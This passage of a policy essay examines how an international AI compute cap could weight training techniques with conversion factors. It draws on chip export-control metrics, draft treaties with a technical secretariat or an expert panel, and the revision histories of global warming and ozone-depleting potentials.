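The Bureau also had to convert older limits in US regulations. For each, it found a chip whose CTP matched the limit, calculated that chip's APP and rounded up. A limit of 6 MTOPS, about the performance of an Intel 386, became 0.00001 WT. An AI regime could convert its cap to a new reference recipe in the same way, using a model trained at the cap. It would then have to update every rule that used the old figure. The Bureau found that one licensing provision still used 500 MTOPS. Officials had repeatedly overlooked it when they raised the main control level, including in 1998, when that level rose from 260 to 2,000 MTOPS.

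Wassenaar members raised the APP threshold again at their December 2009 meeting, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. They raised it further in December 2011 and December 2015 (Federal Register, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, 2012; Federal Register, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, 2016). In October 2023, the Federal Register (2023) described a widespread belief that a single processor would reach up to 2 WT, more than twice the 2006 limit for a whole computer. Export limits rise because there is little point in controlling computers that anyone can buy. An AI cap meant to hold capability steady would instead have to fall as methods improved.

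APP ignores the short number formats in which AI chips do most of their work. US chip rules use Total Processing Performance (TPP) instead, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × the bit length of the operation. MacTOPS is the number of trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second, and the 2 counts each step as two operations. If a chip supports several formats, the highest TPP counts. A TPP of 4,800 brings a chip under the strictest category of control, and so does a TPP of 1,600 if the chip also has at least 5.92 TPP per square millimetre. A chip reaches 4,800 with 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 600 trillion 8-bit ones.

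The United States adopted this version on its own in October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) reports extensive work with technical advisory committees on the parameters and 43 public comments on the earlier rule. That 2022 rule had also used the speed at which chips communicate as a parameter. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that Nvidia designed chips for China around this parameter and that the Bureau then removed it. Export Compliance Daily quotes the Bureau as saying that chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training. AI developers would also design around a conversion table, and they can probably change a training recipe faster than Nvidia can redesign a chip.

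The 2025 rule contains something like a default for unlisted techniques. A factory that makes or packages an advanced logic chip must presume that the chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise, such as with an approved designer's datasheet or, in some cases, by showing that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The factory may estimate the count by multiplying the chip's area by the transistor density of the manufacturing process, and use the detailed design file only for borderline cases. This estimate can be far too high. An AI regime could similarly apply deliberately high factors first, and require full measurements only from developers whose runs exceeded the cap under those factors.

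In January 2026, the US government changed its export policy for some chips but kept the TPP formula. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of exports to China and Macau for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An independent laboratory must confirm the specifications. The same month, President Trump imposed a 25% import duty on chips defined by similar but not identical parameters, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Governments might also reuse an AI conversion table for taxes or subsidies, which would give developers more reasons to dispute its numbers.

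### A number-format rule in a draft treaty

Scher and colleagues count 16-bit (FP16) equivalents or total operations, whichever is higher, and this rule works as a small conversion factor. If equivalence follows bit length, as in the draft's TPP-based measure of chips, a 32-bit operation counts as two 16-bit operations. An 8-bit operation would be equivalent to half a 16-bit operation, but it counts as one because the rule uses the higher figure.

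The official formulas and the draft give the same operation very different weights. The table lists weights relative to a 64-bit operation and omits APP's architecture weights.

| Formula | 64-bit | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTP | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| APP | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TPP | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Scher and colleagues' FP16 rule | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The FP16 rule prevents developers from lowering their counted compute by switching to shorter formats. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips, running 8-bit arithmetic at half their rated speed, would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days. With TPP-style weights, the same run would count as half as much. The stricter FP16 rule makes sense if a model learns about as much from an 8-bit operation as from a 16-bit one. It would overstate effective compute for formats so short that they slow learning.

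### Listing permitted techniques instead

Scher and colleagues propose that the treaty's technical staff maintain a list of permitted methods for medium-sized training runs, called the AI Technique Whitelist. It would apply to runs above 10^22 FLOP. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be prohibited, with exceptions for purposes such as medical technology. Before training starts, technical staff would get access to the code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check that the code uses only listed techniques. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developers could use algorithms from before the agreement, and inspectors would flag anything newer.

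A whitelist is equivalent to a conversion table that gives every listed technique a factor of 1 and every other technique an infinite factor. Whoever keeps the list does not have to measure how much compute a new technique saves. If the only test is whether a method existed on a certain date, deciding whether to list it takes little judgement. A whitelist would also keep a sudden advance like the Transformer out of monitored runs, whereas a conversion table would let it through if the default factor were too low.

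Even with a whitelist, someone has to estimate how efficient the strongest combination of listed techniques is, because developers would use that combination and the raw cap has to be low enough to account for it. A broad entry such as "filtering training data" would also admit filters invented after the treaty began, and an entry for one particular filter would prohibit even trivial changes to it.

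The whitelist is also less flexible than a conversion table in handling new methods. The draft's definition of AI methods includes parallelism strategies, which are ways of dividing work among chips. A table could give a factor of 1 to a new strategy that only ran the same operations faster, but the whitelist would exclude it until someone added it. A table could also allow a method that made models somewhat safer and somewhat more efficient, with a higher factor.

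Inspectors need to see the developer's code under either system, so a whitelist reduces the amount of measurement needed without making inspections less intrusive. A regime could use both, applying a default factor to unlisted techniques in smaller runs and prohibiting them in runs near the cap, where an error in the default would matter most.

### Publishing the table

If a public table lists a factor of 2 for a data technique, every reader learns that the technique halves the compute needed for training. This helps developers outside the treaty and anyone training a model in secret, and it may reveal a trade secret to the inventor's competitors. Export-control formulas largely avoid the problem because they use performance figures that manufacturers already publish in manuals and brochures. A single factor for the state of the art would also reveal little, as would a whitelist of only published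 methods. An accurate itemised table would reveal the most, especially if it showed which techniques become more valuable at larger scales.

The table could group factors into *bands*, for example by rounding every factor up to 1, 2, 4 or 8. This hides how techniques within a band rank and suits the poor precision of the measurements, but it changes which runs are allowed. Rounding the example's 1.5 up to 2 raises the product of its two factors to 4, which puts the run at 1.2×10^25 effective FLOP and prohibits it. Rounding 1.5 down to 1 would put the run at 6×10^24. Developers would also dispute techniques near the edge of a band most, because a small change in the evidence there doubles the factor.

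The other option is a confidential annex. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent in the 1991 START I treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which included a classified agreement on sharing the locations of declared strategic arms. But the other side could copy a training technique, whereas knowing where a missile is does not help it build one. Under the Scher draft, the technical staff would share information about declared training runs with both the United States and China. A confidential annex shared in the same way would keep each country's best methods from the public but not from its main rival.

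Secrecy would also make compliance harder. A developer that cannot see the factors has to submit its recipe and wait for a total, which gives the keeper more power, and outsiders cannot check whether the keeper treats developers alike. A developer could also work out the annex piece by piece by repeatedly submitting pairs of recipes that differ in one technique and comparing the totals.

The arrangement with the fewest drawbacks is probably to publish the reference recipe, the tests, the combination rule and the factors for techniques that are already public, and keep only the factors for unpublished techniques confidential. The keeper would examine unpublished techniques under rules like the draft's for training data, with supervised access, logs and protections against copying. Most developers could then calculate their own totals. A developer with an unpublished technique would learn the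 factor for that technique, but not the factors for its competitors' secret techniques.

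## A technical secretariat that sets the factors

The treaty organisation's permanent staff are the obvious candidate to maintain the conversion table, because they could measure a new technique soon after a developer reports it. But their budget and their director's job would depend on member states, and the states with the most to gain or lose from a factor would probably have the most influence over the staff.

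### From a developer's report to an official value

Suppose the table does not yet list the running example's data technique, so the default factor of 3 puts the run over the cap. The developer asks the secretariat to measure the technique:

1. The developer reports the planned run, including its code, its data and an estimate of the raw compute.
2. Staff compare the recipe with the table and find that the data technique is new.
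3. They measure the technique's factor and report a range, such as 1.6 to 2.6.
4. The director-general proposes a single value in that range.
5. The governing council approves or vetoes the value.

The run fits under the cap if the data factor is at most 2.22. Values of 2 and 2.5 are both consistent with the tests, so the director-general's choice determines whether the run may go ahead.

The effect of a veto depends on which factor it leaves in place. If the council vetoes a proposed value of 2 for the unlisted technique, the default of 3 still applies and the run remains prohibited. If the table already lists the technique at 2 and the council vetoes an increase to 2.5, the run remains legal. A state could use its veto to hold back a foreign developer in the first case or to protect its own developer in the second.

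### Two drafts of a technical body

Two drafts linked to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe such a body in detail: the agreement by Scher and colleagues, and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They share much of their wording, but the agreement leaves control with the United States and China, while the draft treaty creates a more conventional organisation called the International Superintelligence Agency.

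| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Coalition Technical Body | Technical Secretariat |
| Council | The United States and China, with room to add members | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states |
| Ordinary technical changes | Either country can veto | Majority vote |
| Urgent changes | Director-general acts alone, for thirty days | The same |
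| Exceptions to the training limits | Technical body grants them, subject to veto | Two-thirds of the council must agree |
| Budget | Council members pay | All parties pay, on a scale derived from the UN's |

In both drafts, the council appoints the director-general for a four-year term, which it can renew once or cut short.

If inaction would pose a security risk, the director-general can use an emergency power to change the FLOP thresholds immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Under the agreement by Scher and colleagues, either country can refuse approval. Under the treaty draft, the council has 24 hours to seek consensus, after which a majority of the members present and voting decides.

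This power would be useful in a regime with conversion factors, because staff could act on early evidence without making the final decision. Neither draft specifies whether the director-general may reissue a change after it lapses. A treaty should specify this, because otherwise a director-general could keep a temporary change in force indefinitely by renewing it every month.

### What the drafts would have to add

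Both drafts allow thresholds to be adjusted, but neither contains conversion factors. The closest provision is for testing models that developers train within the limits. Scher and colleagues expect these tests to show what capabilities a given amount of training compute can produce, and the technical body would use the results to propose new thresholds. Like a regression on released models, the results could support a shared conversion factor but not a factor for a particular technique.

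Before the secretariat could set separate factors, the treaty would need a definition of effective compute and a reference recipe. It would also have to let the secretariat train its own models, since the drafts only provide for tests of models that developers have already trained. The drafts do list rerunning declared workloads as a way to verify what chips are doing. Staff repeat a computation to check that the developer described it truthfully, and they could measure a factor in a similar way by repeating part of a training run without the new technique.

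The emergency power would need to cover individual factors too. It now covers FLOP thresholds, the size of chip clusters that states must monitor and the boundaries of restricted research. Suppose staff discover that the data technique's true factor is 5 instead of 2. If the director-general could only lower the cap, doing so would also block developers using older methods. Raising the technique's factor for thirty days would affect only the developers that use it.

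Both drafts let the technical body pause a whole class of training runs, which could include every run that uses a certain technique, but only after monitoring has shown worrying capabilities or behaviour. A large factor measured in small, harmless models would not clearly meet that condition.

The table's legal status determines who can change it and how quickly. In the treaty draft, a conference of all parties adopts and revises annexes on the council's recommendation, and it need meet only once a year unless someone calls a special session. The secretariat needs only a council majority to change technical definitions. If the table were an annex, a developer with a new technique might wait months for its factor. Treating the whole table as a technical definition would let eight states, a majority of the council, replace the reference recipe and so change the meaning of the cap. It would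 be better to put the reference recipe and the default factor in an annex and let the council approve individual factors.

### Access to code, data and models

Staff cannot assign a factor to a method they do not know about. The training article (Article IV) of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft requires a report before any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The report must include all the training code, and agency staff must have supervised access to the data. The agreement by Scher and colleagues has a similar rule. Under both drafts, staff can also request the finished model and checkpoints (copies saved during training).

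Developers often adjust a recipe after training has started. Under the drafts, the technical body approves a set of small modifications in advance, and developers must report any they make. In a regime with factors, staff would also have to decide which modifications leave the run's factor unchanged. For example, switching to a better data filter halfway through might raise effective compute substantially even if it changes little code.

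Staff may be able to identify a technique by reading the code, but they have to run it to measure its factor, and the drafts' confidentiality rules make this difficult. Scher and colleagues forbid inspectors to remove data or storage devices from the training facility. The secretariat could run its tests there on the developer's chips, but a developer that wanted a low factor could secretly make the new technique perform badly, so staff would have to choose the settings themselves and supervise the machines closely. They could also repeat some tests at their own laboratory if the treaty let them copy the necessary code and data.

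The two drafts differ most on who receives this information. Under the agreement by Scher and colleagues, the technical body passes everything on to the United States and China, while the agency in the treaty draft keeps information about declared runs to itself unless it finds a violation. Developers would probably be more willing to submit new techniques under the treaty draft's rule.

Under the first rule, two governments could check the secretariat's calculations and challenge a bad one, which is an advantage when setting factors. The secretariat could keep most of this benefit by sharing the test procedure and results with council members while withholding the code. Governments could then question an implausible result, but they would have to ask for more access to reproduce it.

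Staff would also need information about methods that developers fail to declare. Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, has relied on intelligence from member states, for example when it demanded a special inspection of undeclared plutonium production in North Korea. An AI secretariat would probably need similar help to learn that a developer's reported recipe was incomplete. It would then depend on a few governments with strong intelligence services, which would tend to be those with the most at stake in the factors.

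### Computing power and staff

The secretariat could measure a technique at a useful scale with fairly little hardware. At the chip speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 Nvidia H100s could perform about 8.6×10^22 FLOP a day, and they would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices. Running both the reference recipe and the new technique three times at each of 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP would take about eight days. The largest test would be a thirtieth the size of the example run, so the secretariat would still have to extrapolate, but much less than from experiments at 10^19 FLOP.

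Eight days is well within the thirty-day period for an emergency change, so a director-general could raise a factor on preliminary evidence and give the council better evidence before it had to decide. This is the strongest argument for a permanent body, since few other institutions would have the chips, the reference recipe and the staff ready.

But techniques interact, so staff would also need to test them in combination. Once staff have results for the reference recipe, each additional technique takes about four days to test. Testing all 36 innovations that Barnett found in two leading open models would take nearly five months. Testing every pair would require another 630 comparisons and take almost seven more years. Staff would have to choose which combinations to test, and a developer using an untested combination would have to accept the factor implied by the general rule.

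The secretariat may find qualified people harder to get than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and that probably hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. The agreement they propose might make recruitment easier, because it would ban much of the research these people do now. They cite the International Science and Technology Center, which countries established in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work, as a precedent for helping displaced experts.

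A regime that capped compute but allowed research would make companies compete even harder for people who could get more from a fixed amount of compute, and companies could pay them more than a treaty organisation could. The secretariat would therefore find it hardest to hire when it had the most new techniques to measure. It could borrow staff from companies and national institutes, but some would be assessing the methods of their past or future employers.

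Permanent staff also provide continuity. They can preserve the reference recipe, rerun it when software changes, and remember why an earlier director-general chose one value over another. They can still leave inconsistencies, as US export-control officials did when they repeatedly overlooked one old computer-performance limit.

### Pressure from powerful members

In the agreement by Scher and colleagues, the countries with the largest AI industries pay for the technical body and choose its head. The United States and China must both consent to a director-general's appointment and to a second term. A director-general who wants to be reappointed therefore has a reason to avoid setting any factor that either country would resent. A single longer term would remove this incentive, but a government could still delay its contributions or instruct its nationals on the staff.

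The treaty draft spreads this influence more widely. All parties contribute to the budget, and a two-thirds majority of the council appoints the director-general, so no single state can block a candidate. But states would still have unequal influence, because few elected members would have experts able to argue with the secretariat about scaling curves, and some might follow the advice of the country that supplies their chips.

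The harm from a biased factor also depends on whether a powerful state has other ways to block a rival's training runs. Scher and colleagues require written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors before any training run above 10^22 FLOP. Either country can therefore already stop a rival's run, and raising the factor for the rival's technique would add little. The treaty draft has no such requirement, and a run counts as approved if the agency neither responds to the report within thirty days nor asks for more time. Under that draft, the conversion table could become one of the main ways to obstruct a rival.

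Companies could also gain influence over the table. In September 2026, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, objected to "a few companies in Silicon Valley setting the bar" for AI safety, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). He was talking about companies coordinating with each other, but a secretariat could have the same problem without any formal agreement. If most of its staff came from two or three laboratories, they might choose those laboratories' preferred tests and treat their recipes as normal. Smaller developers would then have to prove that their methods deserved a low factor, while the staff would already know the largest developers' recipes.

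### Why official numbers are hard to reopen

Another weakness of permanent bodies is that they can keep a figure despite expert criticism, as the IAEA has done with its "significant quantity." This is the agency's official figure for the amount of nuclear material from which someone could make a bomb, and inspectors use it to judge how large a loss they need to detect. The nuclear-policy analysts Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine argued that the figure is too high because a bomb can require less material.

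An inspectorate has practical reasons to resist such a change. A lower figure would require it to detect smaller losses, which would take more inspections or better instruments at many facilities. The change could also cast doubt on assurances it had already given. These reasons hold even if the critics are right about the physics. The higher figure could be defended as a workable planning standard, but it would then be misleading to treat it as the least material that could make a bomb.

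An AI secretariat would face similar incentives. Suppose it approved the example run with a data factor of 2 and later measured the factor as 2.5. The run would really have used 1.125×10^25 effective FLOP, so the secretariat would have to admit it had allowed a run over the cap. It might be tempted to look for reasons to doubt the new measurement, and the developer and its government would probably encourage it to do so.

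Scher and colleagues point out that countries settled the details of nuclear inspections separately with the IAEA, not in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Keeping technical details out of a treaty makes them legally easier to change, but it does not give anyone a reason to change them.

Inertia would also do more harm in an AI regime. The amount of material needed for a bomb changes slowly, whereas a single factor for the state of the art could be badly out of date after a year. Factors for individual techniques would age more slowly, because a new technique does not directly change the gain from an old one. They could still become wrong when developers used the techniques at larger scales or in new combinations.

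One remedy is to give each factor an expiry date, after which a cautious default applies unless the secretariat renews the value with current evidence. Staff would then have to justify keeping an old value instead of leaving critics to overturn it. This would add to their workload, and if they fell behind, developers would face defaults that nobody had chosen for their techniques. The secretariat could reduce both problems by setting early expiry dates only for factors that are uncertain or widely used near the cap.

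### Canada's proposed Technology Stability Board

A treaty might also give the work to an existing body, if one were suitable. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Prime Minister Mark Carney compared to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. The proposed board would test AI models before release to see whether they are "aligned" with what they are supposed to do, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*.

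The board did not exist in early December 2026. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called it urgent but did not directly answer when reporters asked whether it was confirmed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil-society groups and several politicians and researchers ask the European Union to support the proposal.

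As Canada describes it, the board would test finished models, but a compute cap needs factors before training begins. The board's results could still help calibrate the table. If developers reported their raw compute, the board could use the test results to estimate factors for complete recipes, and a regime could apply those factors when the next developer proposed a similar recipe. To separate the effects of data and architecture, the board would need access to the training code and chips for its own experiments.

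These estimates would also require reliable compute figures. The open letter separately asks the EU to build the capacity to verify what AI companies say about their compute use and evaluation results, because the most demanding obligations in the EU's AI law depend on companies' declarations. The board would also have to rely on developers' declarations if it had no right to inspect their records and chips.

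If the board followed the Financial Stability Board's example, it would make recommendations and states would decide whether to act on them. It could therefore measure techniques and propose factors, but a treaty council would have to make the factors binding. Its membership could be a greater obstacle. Solomon has discussed the plan with ministers from the G7, which does not include China. The United States is home to several of the leading developers, but President Trump has repeatedly opposed AI regulation. A board that included neither the United States nor China could still test public methods and publish its results, but it would have little access to the unpublished techniques whose factors are hardest to set.

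## An expert panel that revises the factors periodically

Under a treaty, outside scientists could recommend the factors. They would meet on a fixed schedule and keep their usual jobs, so the treaty organisation would have less control over their careers than over those of its own staff. However, many of the people who know most about training large models work for AI developers.

Two existing expert panels publish conversion factors and revise them every few years, one for greenhouse gases and the other for chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Governments decide separately whether to use the new values, and under the ozone treaty they have mostly kept the old ones.

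### From review to adoption

Suppose the council appoints fifteen scientists from names that states and scientific academies put forward. Every two years, the panel collects the experiments on each technique, gives less weight to badly tuned experiments, and asks outside reviewers to comment on a draft report. The report gives a range and a recommended value for each factor, along with the tests and run sizes they apply to. The council then votes on the values, and the old table stays in force until it does.

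For the example's data technique, the panel might report a range of 1.6 to 2.6 and recommend 2.1. The run would count as 3×10^24 × 1.5 × 2.1 = 9.45×10^24 effective FLOP, just under the cap. A more cautious council could adopt 2.4, which would raise the total to 1.08×10^25 and prohibit the run. Because the panel would have published its recommendation, anyone could see that the council had chosen to be stricter. The treaty could require the council to explain such a choice in writing and forbid it from picking a value outside the range.

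The main drawback is delay. If a developer reports a new technique a month after the panel's review, the default factor of 3 applies for nearly two years unless somebody has the authority to act between reviews.

### Global warming potentials

Greenhouse gases differ in how much heat they trap and how long they stay in the air. To compare them, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses the global warming potential (GWP). A gas's GWP is the total warming effect of a given mass of it over a set number of years, divided by the effect of the same mass of carbon dioxide (IPCC 2007). Carbon dioxide is the baseline, like the reference recipe, so its GWP is 1 by definition.

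The Carbon Offset Guide (2019) lists how many tonnes of carbon dioxide one tonne of methane counts as in each of four successive IPCC reports.

| IPCC report | Over 20 years | Over 100 years | Over 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 56 | 21 | 6.5 |
| 2001 | 62 | 23 | 7 |
| 2007 | 72 | 25 | 7.6 |
| 2013 | 84 | 28 | not given |

The sixth assessment, from 2021, has three 100-year values for methane. One of them, 27.9, counts the warming from methane itself but not from the carbon dioxide it turns into, according to the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Which methane GWP value do I use?*. The other two depend on the methane's source. *Summary of Abundances, Lifetimes, ODPs, REs, GWPs, and GTPs* (Burkholder, Hodnebrog and colleagues, 2022), an annex to the 2022 international ozone assessment, gives 29.8 for fossil methane and 27 for other methane. Better science can therefore split one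 table entry into several. An AI panel might likewise find that an entry for "filtering training data" covers methods with quite different factors.

Climate treaties specify the set of values that countries must use in their accounts and keep it for a period, so a new IPCC report does not change any country's legal obligations. A country that emits a million tonnes of methane every year would report 21 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent with the 1996 value and 28 million with the 2013 value. If it changed values between two annual reports, its emissions would seem to rise by a third even though it had emitted the same amount of methane. Countries therefore have to switch together and recalculate their past figures, and they will not want to do that often.

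Many of the revisions are also small compared with the uncertainty in the values. The IPCC gave its 2007 values for direct warming an error range of ±35%. For nitrous oxide, whose value was 298, the range is 194 to 402. All four values for this gas in the Carbon Offset Guide, between 265 and 310, fall inside it. Later revisions can also reverse earlier ones. The 100-year value for HFC-23, an industrial gas, was 11,700 in 1996, 12,000 in 2001, 14,800 in 2007 and 12,400 in 2013. A treaty that adopted each new value immediately would have raised the factor by 23% in 2007 and reversed most of that increase in 2013.

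The largest disagreement is about the 100-year period. Methane lasts about 12 years in the air, whereas some carbon dioxide remains for centuries, so methane looks worse over a short period. With the 2013 values, choosing 20 years instead of 100 triples methane's factor, from 28 to 84. Scientific revisions over the previous 17 years had raised the 100-year value by only a third. The IPCC acknowledges well-documented shortcomings of the GWP, particularly for short-lived gases, but no measurement can establish the right number of years. People have reason to prefer 20 years if they worry most about warming in the next few decades, and 100 or 500 if they are more concerned with the distant future. A country with many cattle or gas fields also benefits from the longer periods, because they make its emissions look smaller.

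People can even disagree about which kind of warming to count. GWP adds up the warming effect over a period, but Burkholder and colleagues also list a measure based on the temperature change at the end of the period. By that measure, a tonne of fossil methane counts as 7.46 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 100 years, about a quarter of its GWP.

An AI panel would face the same problem in choosing between a coding test and a more general one. It could publish a factor for each and leave the choice to the council. States should choose before they see the results, because afterwards each would favour the test that gave its own developers the lowest factors.

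### Ozone-depleting potentials

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its conversion factor is the ozone-depleting potential (ODP), which is the ozone loss from a given mass of a substance divided by the loss from the same mass of CFC-11, a refrigerant. OzonAction's *Ozone Depleting Potential (ODP) of Refrigerants* (2016), a UN fact sheet, explains that countries report plain tonnes and the treaty's secretariat multiplies them by the official ODPs. Halon-1301, used in fire extinguishers, has an official ODP of 10, so 100 tonnes of it count as 1,000.

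The treaty lists the official ODPs in its annexes. According to a footnote in UNEP's *Annex A*, they are estimates that "will be reviewed and revised periodically". Three panels review them. UNEP's *Synthesis of the 2022 assessment reports* says they cover science, environmental effects, and technology and economics, and each reports every four years.

Article 2(9) of the treaty, in the current text reproduced by Lawreader, allows the member states to adjust ODPs on the basis of the panels' assessments. The secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting that votes on it. States try to reach consensus and, if they fail, can adopt the change by a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, without ratification by any parliament,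 and normally takes effect six months after the official notice.

The original text in UNEP's *Article 2* required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the members' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. A compute treaty with a similar rule, weighted by each state's AI chips, would probably let the United States block any factor on its own. The current rule, which counts states in two groups, would give more power to countries with few chips.

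The article lets members quickly adjust the ODP of a substance the treaty already lists, but adding a substance requires the separate amendment procedure. The same limit would be a serious flaw in an AI table, since most of the work would be on techniques that did not exist when states signed the treaty. The council would need to be able to add techniques as easily as it revises the factors for those already listed.

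### Official values and later estimates

OzonAction compares the treaty's values with those in five scientific assessments:

| Substance | Treaty | 1998 | 2002 | 2006 | 2010 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | 1.1 | 1.20 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Halon-1301 | 10 | 13 | 12 | 16 | 15.9 | 15.2 |
| Methyl bromide | 0.6 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.66 | – |

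The treaty overstates the damage from CFC-12 by about a third, going by Burkholder and colleagues' 2022 estimate of 0.75. It understates the damage from halon-1301 by about a third, going by the 2014 estimate. Burkholder and colleagues note that their figures may differ from the treaty's because they use newer data and methods.

The members have rarely used their power to change ODPs. UNEP's *Decision I/9* records that at their first meeting they gave halon-2402, previously listed as "to be determined", a value of 6.0. In December 1995 they lowered the ODP of methyl bromide, a pesticide, from 0.7 to 0.6, with effect from 1 January 1997, according to the official notice reproduced in the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995). Methyl bromide's ODP is the only one they changed in the adjustments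 of 1995, 1997 and 1999, according to the same database's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. CFC-12 and halon-1301 still have values of 1.0 and 10.0.

The one revision probably didn't change any country's obligations, because methyl bromide is the only substance in its annex and the limits are percentages of what each country used in 1991. A country that used 1,000 tonnes that year had a baseline of 700 weighted tonnes with the old ODP and 600 with the new one. A freeze at the 1991 level allowed it 1,000 tonnes either way, provided that officials recalculated the baseline.

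When the Montreal Protocol's members wanted to protect the ozone layer more, they tightened the limits. In 1995 they agreed that developed countries would end most uses of methyl bromide by 2010, and two years later they moved the date up to 2005. This was a political decision about how fast to act, and they could make it without arguing over the chemistry. An AI regime could do the same by lowering its compute cap and leaving the conversion table unchanged.

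### When outdated factors matter

The Montreal Protocol has succeeded despite its old factors. Its members have phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). This success doesn't show that an AI regime could neglect its factors, because two features of the ozone treaty make errors in factors less harmful there.

The Montreal Protocol's limits are percentages of each country's own past use. If a chemical's ozone-depleting potential is set a third too high, the baseline and the current total are both too high, and the error cancels for a country that always uses the same mix of chemicals. An AI cap of 10^25 effective FLOP is an absolute number, so an error in a conversion factor changes which training runs it allows.

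The treaty's limits also fall to zero. Developed countries had to stop most production and use of halons by 1994 and of the main CFCs by 1996. A limit of zero is the same under any weights, so the weights mattered only during the phase-out, though they could do some damage then. The treaty counts halon-1301 at 10 and halon-1211 at 3, while *ozone depleting substances*, a table from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives scientific estimates of 15.9 and 7.9. When the limit on halons as a group took effect in 1992, a country could have replaced one tonne of halon-1301 with 3.3 tonnes of halon-1211 and reported the same total. By the scientific estimates, the harm would have risen by about two-thirds, from 15.9 to 26.

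AI developers could make similar substitutions for as long as a compute cap lasted. If the table lists two techniques at 1.5 but their true gains are 1.5 and 2.5, every developer near the cap will use the second. An outdated table therefore tends to get worse with use, because developers seek out the techniques it understates.

The Montreal Protocol does not limit ozone-depleting chemicals that factories turn into other products, because its members believed that only 0.5% of this material escaped and that production would decline. This may have been the treaty's most damaging technical assumption. Down To Earth reports that an April 2026 study in *Nature Communications* found that use of these chemicals rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% escapes. The resulting emissions could delay the recovery of part of the ozone layer by about seven years. An AI panel could make the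 same kind of mistake, even if it kept every listed factor accurate, with compute that an AI treaty leaves out, such as the compute used to train the larger model in distillation, so its reviews should cover the exemptions as well as the factors.

### Defaults, reference values and mistakes

The annexes also contain two default rules, one that can overstate a substance's harm and one that can understate it. Where an entry gives a range of ODPs for a group of closely related molecules, UNEP's *Annex C* requires countries to use the highest value. For one group of bromine compounds the range is 0.3 to 7.5, so the least harmful member may count at 25 times its real effect. But the annex lists the most commercially viable substances separately with their own values, which avoids the worst overstatements where they would matter most. A substance with no listed GWP counts as zero until the members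 adopt one.

In the example, the first rule would set the data factor at 2.6 and prohibit the run. The second would be similar to a default of 1 for unlisted techniques. The highest-value rule seems better for a cap meant to prevent dangerous models, as long as the panel gives widely used techniques their own entries. Like a high default, it also gives developers a reason to pay for better evidence.

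Scientists can estimate ODPs for chemicals that nobody has tested in detail, which makes the ozone panel's work much easier than an AI panel's would be. For a compound containing chlorine, Burkholder and colleagues use atmospheric models or the formula

ODP = (n/3) × (f/f₁₁) × (τ/τ₁₁) × (M₁₁/M)

Here n is the number of chlorine atoms in the molecule, f is the fraction of them that it releases in the stratosphere, τ is its lifetime and M is its molecular mass. The subscript 11 marks the values for CFC-11, which has three chlorine atoms. Such methods can cover 274 compounds in one chemical family alone. Training techniques have no similar formula. A panel cannot work out a data filter's factor from a few measurable properties of the filter, so somebody has to train models with the filter to find it.

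Under this formula, a new estimate of the reference gas's lifetime also changes the ODP of every other gas. The EPA's table gives CFC-11 a lifetime of 45 years, and Burkholder and colleagues now give 52. If nothing else in the formula changes, this revision lowers every other ODP by 13%. That is close to the 11% drop in the estimate for CFC-12 between 2010 and 2014, although other inputs may have changed as well. In an AI regime, better settings for the reference recipe could likewise lower the factors of techniques that nobody had retested. The panel would have to check whether the same settings also improved the newer recipes, and recalculate the whole table if they did not.

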